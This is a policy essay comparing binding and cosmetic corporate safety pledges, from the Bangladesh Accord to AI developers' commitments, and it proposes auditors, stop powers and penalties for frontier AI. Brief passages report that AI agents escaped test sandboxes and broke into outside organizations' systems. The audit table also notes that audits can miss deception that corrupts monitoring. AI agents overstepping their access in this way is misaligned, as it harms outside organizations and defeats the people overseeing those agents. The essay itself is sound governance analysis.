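Anthropic's listing produced no new safety duty, and most of the other campaigns created no duty that outsiders could enforce. The table compares the cases on the five questions that help tell a binding promise from a cosmetic one. The answers concern the company with the public name (the brand, trader, mining company or AI developer), not its suppliers.

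| Case | Precise duty? | Independent inspector? | Public findings that name the company? | Outsider can impose a cost? | Costly to leave? | Verdict and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing codes and audits | Partly | No | No | No | No | Cosmetic on building safety (April 2013) |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, until it expires | Binding (December 2026) |
| Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Effective, not binding on brands (December 2018) |
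| Soy moratorium | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Effective, then abandoned (January 2026) |
| Responsible Care | No | Partly, from 2005 | No | No | No | Mostly cosmetic (2010) |
| Sullivan Principles | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Voluntary, then replaced by law (1986) |
| Mine-waste dam standard | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Partly | No | Undecided (November 2026) |
| Kenyan data work | No | No | No | Partly, in court | No | No rule, lawsuits pending (November 2026) |
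| OpenAI's Pentagon terms | Partly | No | No | No | No | Impossible to verify (March 2026) |
| AI developers' safety commitments | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Not binding (February 2026) |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly | Yes at Anthropic, partly at OpenAI | Partly | No | No | Real scrutiny, no power to stop a model (December 2026) |
| Anthropic's listing | No | No | No | Partly | No | No new safety duty (November 2026) |

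Only the Accord clearly lets an outsider penalize a company. The Alliance and the soy moratorium gave outsiders no such power, but they also changed what happened in factories and forests. A scheme can be effective for years without being binding, so the features that make companies act may differ from those that make them keep their commitments.

### Testing seven explanations

A visible disaster explains only some of the cases. The Accord followed Rana Plaza, and the mine-waste standard followed Brumadinho. But the soy moratorium followed a campaign, and Responsible Care had no penalties even though it followed the deadliest industrial accident on record. Gap rejected the binding safety plan in October 2012, a month after the Karachi factory fire, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. A disaster can hurry companies into signing, but what they sign depends on which text is ready. Companies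 have also kept joining the Accord without a new disaster.

In nearly every case, the harm could be traced to named companies, because campaigners need a specific company to target. Greenpeace could reach the grain traders only through McDonald's. But newspapers also named Nike, Union Carbide and OpenAI, and the results were, respectively, audits that missed the worst dangers, a code without penalties and a contract that ended early. Naming a company seems necessary to start the pressure, but it has little influence on what kind of promise follows.

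Binding regimes imposed duties that outsiders could check. Satellites could spot a newly cleared field, and an engineer could see that a factory had no fire doors. Responsible Care's early record on accidents is the main exception, because members seem to have improved without outside checks. A checkable duty is not sufficient either, since inspectors' reports on Tazreen's blocked exits changed nothing.

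**A few buyers had power over many suppliers.** *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, July 2026) puts the signatories' share of Amazon soy purchases at about 90%, so a farmer they excluded had few other customers. The Alliance's members could exclude a factory in the same way. But clothing brands had similar power before 2013 and rarely used it together, and Meta used its power over Sama to leave. So concentrated buyers can impose a rule, but only once they want one. This explains less about chemical makers, mining companies and AI developers, which run the dangerous operations themselves.

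One difference was whether companies had a counterpart able to sue them. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) attributes the Accord's results to its legal force, workers' share in running it, and the duty to drop unsafe suppliers. It also reports that building safety in Bangladesh improved greatly even while brands were squeezing their suppliers. Workers there registered 228 new unions between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, but then the government began rejecting more applications. Safety and organizing rights were both at issue after the same disaster, but the Accord covered only safety. That favours the contract as an explanation, although a fire door is also easier to check than the freedom to organize. The Alliance and the soy moratorium show that companies can act without a counterpart able to sue, and the Kenyan moderators' experience shows that a right to sue may take years to produce anything.

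**A low cost of compliance.** The soy moratorium best fits the idea that companies keep commitments that cost them little. Rausch and colleagues estimate that farmers had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of land cleared before the cutoff date on which to expand. Mato Grosso then made membership expensive. According to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026), the traders' association said in January that companies could stay in the pact if they gave up the state's tax breaks. By July the pact's website listed no companies. But a low cost doesn't ensure that companies make a commitment, and a high one doesn't always stop them. OpenAI could have doubled the Kenyan labellers' pay at little expense, yet that did not help them, while the Accord's brands accepted an open-ended bill for repairs.

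**Binding regimes needed governments to tolerate them.** Mato Grosso's tax law broke the soy moratorium, and a Bangladeshi court nearly closed the Accord's inspectorate. After Brazil's Supreme Court upheld both the moratorium and the state laws against it, Greenpeace Brazil's Angela Barbarulo told Sá Pessoa that she saw "an apparent contradiction". But tolerance alone achieves little, since governments also tolerated Responsible Care and the factory audits. Foreign governments can push back against laws that undermine a scheme. Rausch and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law in its case for a 25% tariff on Brazil.

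### The conditions for a binding result

The cases suggest that a scheme changes conduct when campaigners can name the company, the duty is precise and someone independent checks compliance. To last after public attention fades, it also needs an outsider who can penalize companies for breaching or leaving it. A hostile government can undo a scheme without such an outsider, and may damage one that has it.

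The evidence for the outsider's role is weaker than the table suggests. The Accord is the only binding private agreement in the table, so any feature unique to it will appear to explain its success. The Alliance is the nearest thing to a control group, because it began within months of the Accord, in the same country and after the same disaster, but without unions or arbitration. Most of its factories also made their repairs. However, the Alliance faced constant comparison with the Accord and grew stricter over time, so it might have done less without the Accord.

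### Protests, labels and the threat of law

Famous campaigns are a biased sample, because people forget the ones that companies ignored. Larger samples show how strong the underlying pressures usually are.

Protests lower share prices slightly. The New York Times reported 342 protests against listed American companies between 1962 and 1990 for which share-price data exist. From 20 trading days before the protest to five days after, the targets' shares lost an average of 1.03% relative to the return expected from market movements. In 68 cases, other company news, such as an acquisition or an earnings announcement, came out in the same period. Without those cases, the loss was 0.40%, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

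The subject of the protest mattered more than its size. Share prices fell about 4 percentage points more around protests about labour than around protests on most other subjects, and about 5.5 points more around those about consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 points. An accompanying boycott made no significant difference, and companies that were already in the news a lot lost less. Investors seem to have reacted most when a protest suggested trouble with people the company depended on, and the victims of distant harm are rarely among them. The figures cover only the days around each protest, so they can't show whether any company changed its conduct.

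Shoppers will reward a company for treating strangers well, but only to a limited extent. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira ran two experiments in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009, using two coffees that were both certified Fair Trade. In the first, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks while the others used a similar label with only the brand name, and then the stores swapped. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

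In the second experiment, the stores raised the price by a dollar a pound and told shoppers that the increase supported Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, normally $11.99, held fairly steady. Sales of the cheaper one, normally $10.99, fell by 30% as shoppers switched to unlabelled coffee, so its revenue fell by about 24% despite the 9% higher price. Surveys had suggested that shoppers would be much more generous. In one that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents extra per pound.

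Clothing shoppers behaved similarly. In *Socially Conscious Consumer*, Hainmueller and Hiscox tested labels about fair labour standards in 111 Banana Republic factory stores, with Gap's cooperation. The labels raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14% and had no discernible effect on cheaper ones. In the inequality p(S + R) > C, these shoppers add something to R, the business a company stands to lose, but many of them will not pay much towards C, the cost of compliance. They could also see a label when choosing, which buyers of animal feed or AI subscriptions usually cannot.

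The evidence on the threat of law comes from American factories that promised regulators they would police themselves. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes an early study by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short of a programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency. On average, factories that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely. But the improvement came from factories with clean records, and Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement at those with a history of violations.

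*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when factories covered by the Clean Air Act kept such promises. Factories were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were again the least reliable. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

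This matches the chemical industry's experience, where a code without penalties gave the worst performers cover. It also complicates the case for pressure, because a company that promises something only to escape punishment may drop it once the threat fades. Campaigners who win a promise that way therefore need inspections more.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, reputation can produce real rules. No law made H&M sign the Accord or Cargill stop buying soy from newly cleared land. The soy traders kept their promise for more than 19 years, and Rausch and colleagues call it "the most impactful voluntary supply-chain policy ever implemented". Some of those researchers work for groups that backed the pact, but the earlier comparison of the Amazon with the Cerrado also found a large effect. On this reading, a contract like the Accord is a product of reputational pressure, since the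 unions had no other way to make brands sign.

The other reading is that reputation works only when backed by law or a contract. The soy pact relied on government monitoring and collapsed because of a state law, the Sullivan Principles became compulsory only when Congress made them so, and the brands in the Accord were subject to arbitration. Self-policing by American factories also worked best where inspectors were watching.

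The two readings differ mainly over how to judge the soy moratorium. If a rule counts as real when it changes conduct for two decades, the first reading is right and the word "only" in the second is too strong. If a rule must also hold when keeping it becomes expensive, the moratorium failed. The stricter standard makes more sense for preventing rare catastrophes, because a safeguard that a company drops under commercial pressure may be missing when it is needed. The second reading has more support by that standard, because in most of the cases, companies under pressure to abandon a costly promise did so unless an outsider could hold them to it.

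Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best counterexample, because no outsider could have made the company keep its limits. But the refusal attracted users, so its net cost may have been small. In the same month, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

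## What a binding safety agreement among AI developers would need

The closest equivalent to the Bangladesh Accord among AI developers is a voluntary text that six companies signed in September 2026. President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan from the same companies that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the six would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with control standards and board reviews scheduled for January.

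Nobody has a right to enforce a "morally binding" promise. If a company hires a lenient auditor or ignores a strict one, outsiders can only complain, just as unions could only complain about Walmart under the Alliance.

### The Accord's clauses in AI terms

Two other texts fill some of the gaps. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a legal framework for the most advanced models, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises. In October Rosenbacke and colleagues sketched a contract that would let an outsider halt a developer's work.

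| Clause in the Bangladesh Accord | Equivalent for AI developers | Nearest text or practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories: brands and two union federations | Developers and a body that speaks for people whom a model could harm | White House accord | The outside body; Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers |
| Duties: name every supplier, repair on schedule | Name every large training run, finish set checks before the next step | Rosenbacke and colleagues | A list that a company cannot rewrite alone |
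| Independent chief inspector | Inspector with an employee's access | METR at Anthropic | Protection against losing that access |
| Reports public within six weeks | The same, without details that help attackers | Anthropic's proposed six-monthly risk reports | The inspector's own findings, on a deadline |
| Arbitration at the unions' request | Arbitration at the outside body's request | None | The whole clause |
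| Awards that home courts enforce | Payments, or orders to withdraw a model | Fines under state and EU law | A penalty that a private party can claim |
| Brands make repairs affordable | Developers pay into a common inspection fund | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Anyone to run the fund |
| Five-year term | Fixed term, with notice before leaving | None | A price for leaving |

The clause on developers' duties would be the hardest to draft, because no inspector could catch a company breaking a promise as vague as "keep risk low". Rosenbacke and colleagues name three actions that an outsider should be able to halt: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). Each developer would also announce in advance which reviews it must finish before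 its next step, and publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Those two figures can show that checking is falling behind, but they don't measure safety, since a long review can still be poor.

The 2026 break-ins suggest some duties that would be easy to check. A signatory could promise not to run a cyberattack test until an inspector has confirmed that the test machines cannot reach the internet. This check could have caught the mistaken connections behind the four cases Anthropic disclosed. Because Australia's government heard nothing for months after the Medicare breach, a signatory could also promise to warn any organization within three days of learning that its own agents had entered that organization's systems.

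Test methods will go out of date well within five years. A committee with equal seats for developers and outsiders could update them, while the duty to admit inspectors stayed fixed. If a company had to give a year's notice before leaving, and keep admitting inspectors during that year, it could not quit on the day it had to delay a model.

### The frontier AI auditing proposal

The fullest plan for the inspectors is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published in January 2026. It defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to non-public information and would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction.

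They would also examine the whole company, not just the products it sells, because a model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in later showed.

The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, meaning how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
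| 2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, sample training logs, staff across departments | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections of buildings | Wholly new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

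Level 1 was achievable when the proposal appeared, and the proposal called for the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. It estimated that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if investment began quickly. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic comes close to level 2 in length and access to staff. At the top levels, auditors would no longer have to assume that the company is honest.

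The rules on independence address several of the failures at Ali Enterprises and Brumadinho. Payment must not depend on the result, and at level 3 it must come from someone other than the company under audit. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Companies would use standard contracts, so they could not shop for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. A certificate would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed materially, whereas RINA's certificate for the Karachi factory stayed valid however the building changed. A separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

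Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce were among the co-authors, and their organizations would gain work from such a system. But the estimated costs make it hard to argue that audits are too expensive. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in more than $7 million in revenue an hour, which by these rough estimates would pay for a year of the most intensive audits. The greater weakness is that an auditor could report a dangerous release but not prevent it.

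### Who outside a developer could stop a model

Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn the embedded evaluator, who can only warn or publish, into a supervisor. All participating developers would pay for supervisors through a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. A concern would go to a named executive, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If the company still went ahead, the supervisor could halt any of the three listed actions.

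The contract would have to state what evidence a stop requires and how long the stop lasts. Only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, and the developer would have a fast right of appeal. The supervisor would publish every override with the name of the person who ordered it. A supervisor who never used the power would also have to explain why, because Swiss regulators never used the strongest of their broad powers over Credit Suisse before the bank collapsed in 2023.

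The plan for the independent body needs more work. The body would have five to seven members, none from a developer under review, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of its funding. The paper's outline limits it to judging whether companies have given checkable answers about who holds power, and it would not inspect models. But it would also decide whether to extend a stop that rests on technical evidence, so it would need its own expert staff or the right to appoint experts.

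Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw or move the work abroad. They therefore describe publication as the first step, a contract as the second and legislation as the last.

### Who could take the unions' place

The union federations could sign the Accord, bring a claim and keep operating even if they angered a brand. The people an AI model might harm have no such organization, partly because nobody knows in advance who they are.

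Business customers could withhold the most money from developers. A hospital group could refuse to buy from a developer that has no supervisor, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect buyers to prefer models whose use they can defend to a regulator. But most customers want the newest model quickly, and they have little reason to spend money protecting strangers.

Insurers already profit from preventing accidents, and they could make an audit a condition of cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because they cannot estimate it, and recommends that governments require AI suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers such harm. Without such a rule, a developer with more than $100 billion in hand can go uninsured.

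**Staff** can see a breach before anyone else, and their skills are scarce. But they would need an organization to sign for them, and those with valuable shares might lose money if they used it to enforce the agreement. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows how exposed employees may feel when talking to evaluators.

A standards body could write the technical rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch one by early 2027, without government oversight. If they also control its board, it will resemble the chemical industry's association, which was reluctant to punish its own members.

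Governments can enforce an agreement, but they also buy AI for their militaries and intelligence agencies, and might use their rights to demand fewer limits.

The most promising arrangement would combine several of these groups. An independent foundation could sign the contracts and hold the right to take disputes to arbitration, with seats for patients' groups, consumer organizations and technical experts. Large customers and insurers could then require membership, which would make leaving expensive. No such foundation exists, and campaigners would do better to create one than to ask developers for another statement of principles.

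### How large a penalty would have to be

For an AI developer, the cost of compliance C in the inequality p(S + R) > C comes mostly from delay. The following example uses invented figures to show the scale.

Suppose a developer sells $5 billion a month, slightly less than Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. An inspector asks it to hold back a model for a month, and rivals take 10% of its sales, or $500 million a month. The total cost of complying, C, depends on how long the rivals keep those customers. If the developer secretly releases the model and is exposed, assume it loses $600 million in business (R), about what a large ChatGPT boycott could have cost OpenAI in a year. The table shows the penalty S above which complying would be cheaper, which is C/p − R, where p is the chance of exposure.

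| Rivals keep the customers for | Cost of delay, C | Penalty if p = 0.9 | Penalty if p = 0.5 | Penalty if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.5 billion | None | $0.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 6 months | $3 billion | $2.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $29.4 billion |
| 2 years | $12 billion | $12.7 billion | $23.4 billion | $119.4 billion |

With an even chance of discovery, the penalty must be about $5.4 billion in the middle case, more than 2,300 times the $2.3 million settlement under the Accord. Even in the mildest case, it must be about 170 times the settlement. The Accord could work with small sums because a sprinkler system costs a brand little compared with its sales.

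These figures may overstate C because they count lost sales instead of lost profit. They may also greatly understate it, because a company that expects AI to speed up its own research could value a month's lead far above a month's sales.

Better inspection also lowers the necessary penalty. In the middle row of the table, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts it from $29.4 billion to $2.7 billion, and the inspectors cost only millions.

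Collecting billions under a private contract would be difficult. American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment that punishes a breach instead of estimating the other side's loss, and a foundation would lose little money if a developer cheated. An arbitrator could instead order the developer to withdraw the model. If a breach had an even chance of being discovered, the withdrawal would have to last about twice as long as the avoided delay to deter cheating. Making every developer wait at the same time would reduce what each one loses by waiting, because rivals could not take its customers, but it would raise problems under competition law.

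### Competition law

Dario Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem in his September essay calling for a slower pace. He asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

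*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint rests on the companies' public statements. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior staff at several developers about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask the government for rules, but they object to a private agreement to slow down together. Public expressions of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed contract would be much stronger.

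The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption but have received little encouragement. The Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reflects the administration's suspicion. Law360 also reports, in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

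Most specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted official guidance. Companies can describe a joint plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. One specialist warned that regulators may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. The warning rests on a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

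Campaigners should draft the agreement with the legal risk in mind. Each developer could sign its own contract with the outside foundation and promise to pass certain tests, without promising its rivals anything about speed. That would be easier to defend than a common pause. But Rosenbacke and colleagues want the stops to take effect only after enough developers have signed, as with a treaty. This condition would reduce the disadvantage of signing first, but it would also make the separate contracts look more like a single agreement among competitors. Developers should get a business review letter before they sign, because the soy traders won their case in Brazil only after they had left the moratorium.

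### Other obstacles

**No buyer has enough power.** The soy traders bought most of the Amazon's crop, but AI developers sell to millions of customers, none of whom could shut a developer out of the market. Developers do depend on a few companies for chips and data centres, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could make supervision a condition of service. But some of these suppliers also compete with developers or own shares in them. Google does both, so it would be a poor enforcer.

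Most of the Accord's brands signed only after Rana Plaza collapsed. Waiting for a comparable AI disaster could be too late, since some failures may be impossible to reverse. The break-ins were a warning that killed no one, and they helped produce the access pledges within months. A duty to report near misses would make more use of such warnings. But developers may not be able to explain an incident correctly when they first report it, as OpenAI's delay in understanding its agents' traffic showed.

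**Nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe.** Inspectors can check whether a company did what it promised, such as repeating a test or closing off a network, but this may not make models safer. In the chemical industry, auditors certified management systems and accidents did not fall. An agreement could guard against that by putting the burden of proof on the developer. If the experts cannot agree on any evidence that would show a model to be safe enough, the developer may not release it. Developers would resist that clause more than any other, and the experts would come under great pressure to agree.

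**States want secrecy and control.** Public inspectors cannot report on a model's classified uses, but inspectors with security clearance could check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting states keep the contents of a decision record secret, but not its existence. The Pentagon, which already feared interference by Anthropic, might still object to an outsider with the power to halt models.

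**Some developers will stay outside.** Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and no supervisor can withdraw it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use. Fifteen relied on technology already in commercial service, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its built-in safeguards, though a cloud platform hosting the model can still apply its own. An agreement among American developers would therefore reduce the danger only from their own models. The Accord had the same limit, and its inspectors still made many factories safer. The comparison is weaker if a single uncontrolled model can cause a catastrophe.

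### What the law already supplies

Some of the clauses a private agreement would need already exist in law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a company can now face a legal penalty for breaking its own safety commitments.

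That penalty is tiny compared with the sums in the worked example. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause, since it gave its reasons publicly.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For the developer in the worked example, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion. With an even chance of discovery, a fine of that size would deter a breach if rivals kept the customers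 for only a month, but not if they kept them for six. Ansari also points out that the threshold counts only the computing power used in training, although a company can make a model more capable by using more computing power on each answer.

The United States has shown that an outside body can force a developer to withdraw a model. According to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a June executive order called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. But the administration has refused to release information about its testing framework, so the public cannot tell what would justify another forced withdrawal. The government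 could also use this power for reasons unrelated to safety.

None of these laws gives foreign victims, or a group acting for them, the kind of arbitration right the unions had, or provides an inspector independent of both the company and the state. Anthropic's proposal would partly fill the second gap. The Decoder reports that developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a rating and assignment system that prevents "evaluator shopping". This resembles the Gujarat experiment. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Critics may see the proposal as an attempt to lock in Anthropic's lead, but the company could answer them by signing a contract to accept an assigned evaluator without waiting for Congress.

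### Campaigning against one company at a time

Animal welfare groups offer a different route to such a contract. Over about a decade they won some 3,000 policies from food companies, including many promises to stop using eggs from caged hens. By the movement's own count, 88% of the companies whose deadline had passed kept those promises. Professional campaigners picked one company, asked for one change and kept up the pressure until it agreed. Some groups negotiated while others protested, which made the negotiators easier to deal with by comparison. AI safety has had many policy researchers and some protesters, but few organizations that run sustained campaigns like these.

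The main doubt is about cost. Cage-free eggs may add a modest percentage to the price of one ingredient, so even a medium-sized campaign can cost a company more than giving in, whereas an AI developer that delays a model could lose billions. Demands for AI safety are also less clear than a demand for cage-free eggs, because experts still disagree about what an adequate safety test is.

Campaigners can allow for both problems by asking for inspection before they ask for delay. Accepting an assigned evaluator, publishing that evaluator's findings and warning the victims of a break-in would cost a developer very little relative to its sales. A company can also promise to follow a standard that doesn't exist yet. When animal groups did not know which chicken breeds suffered least, they asked companies to use whichever breeds an independent certifier later approved. Developers could make a similar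 promise about safety tests, provided they do not control the certifier.
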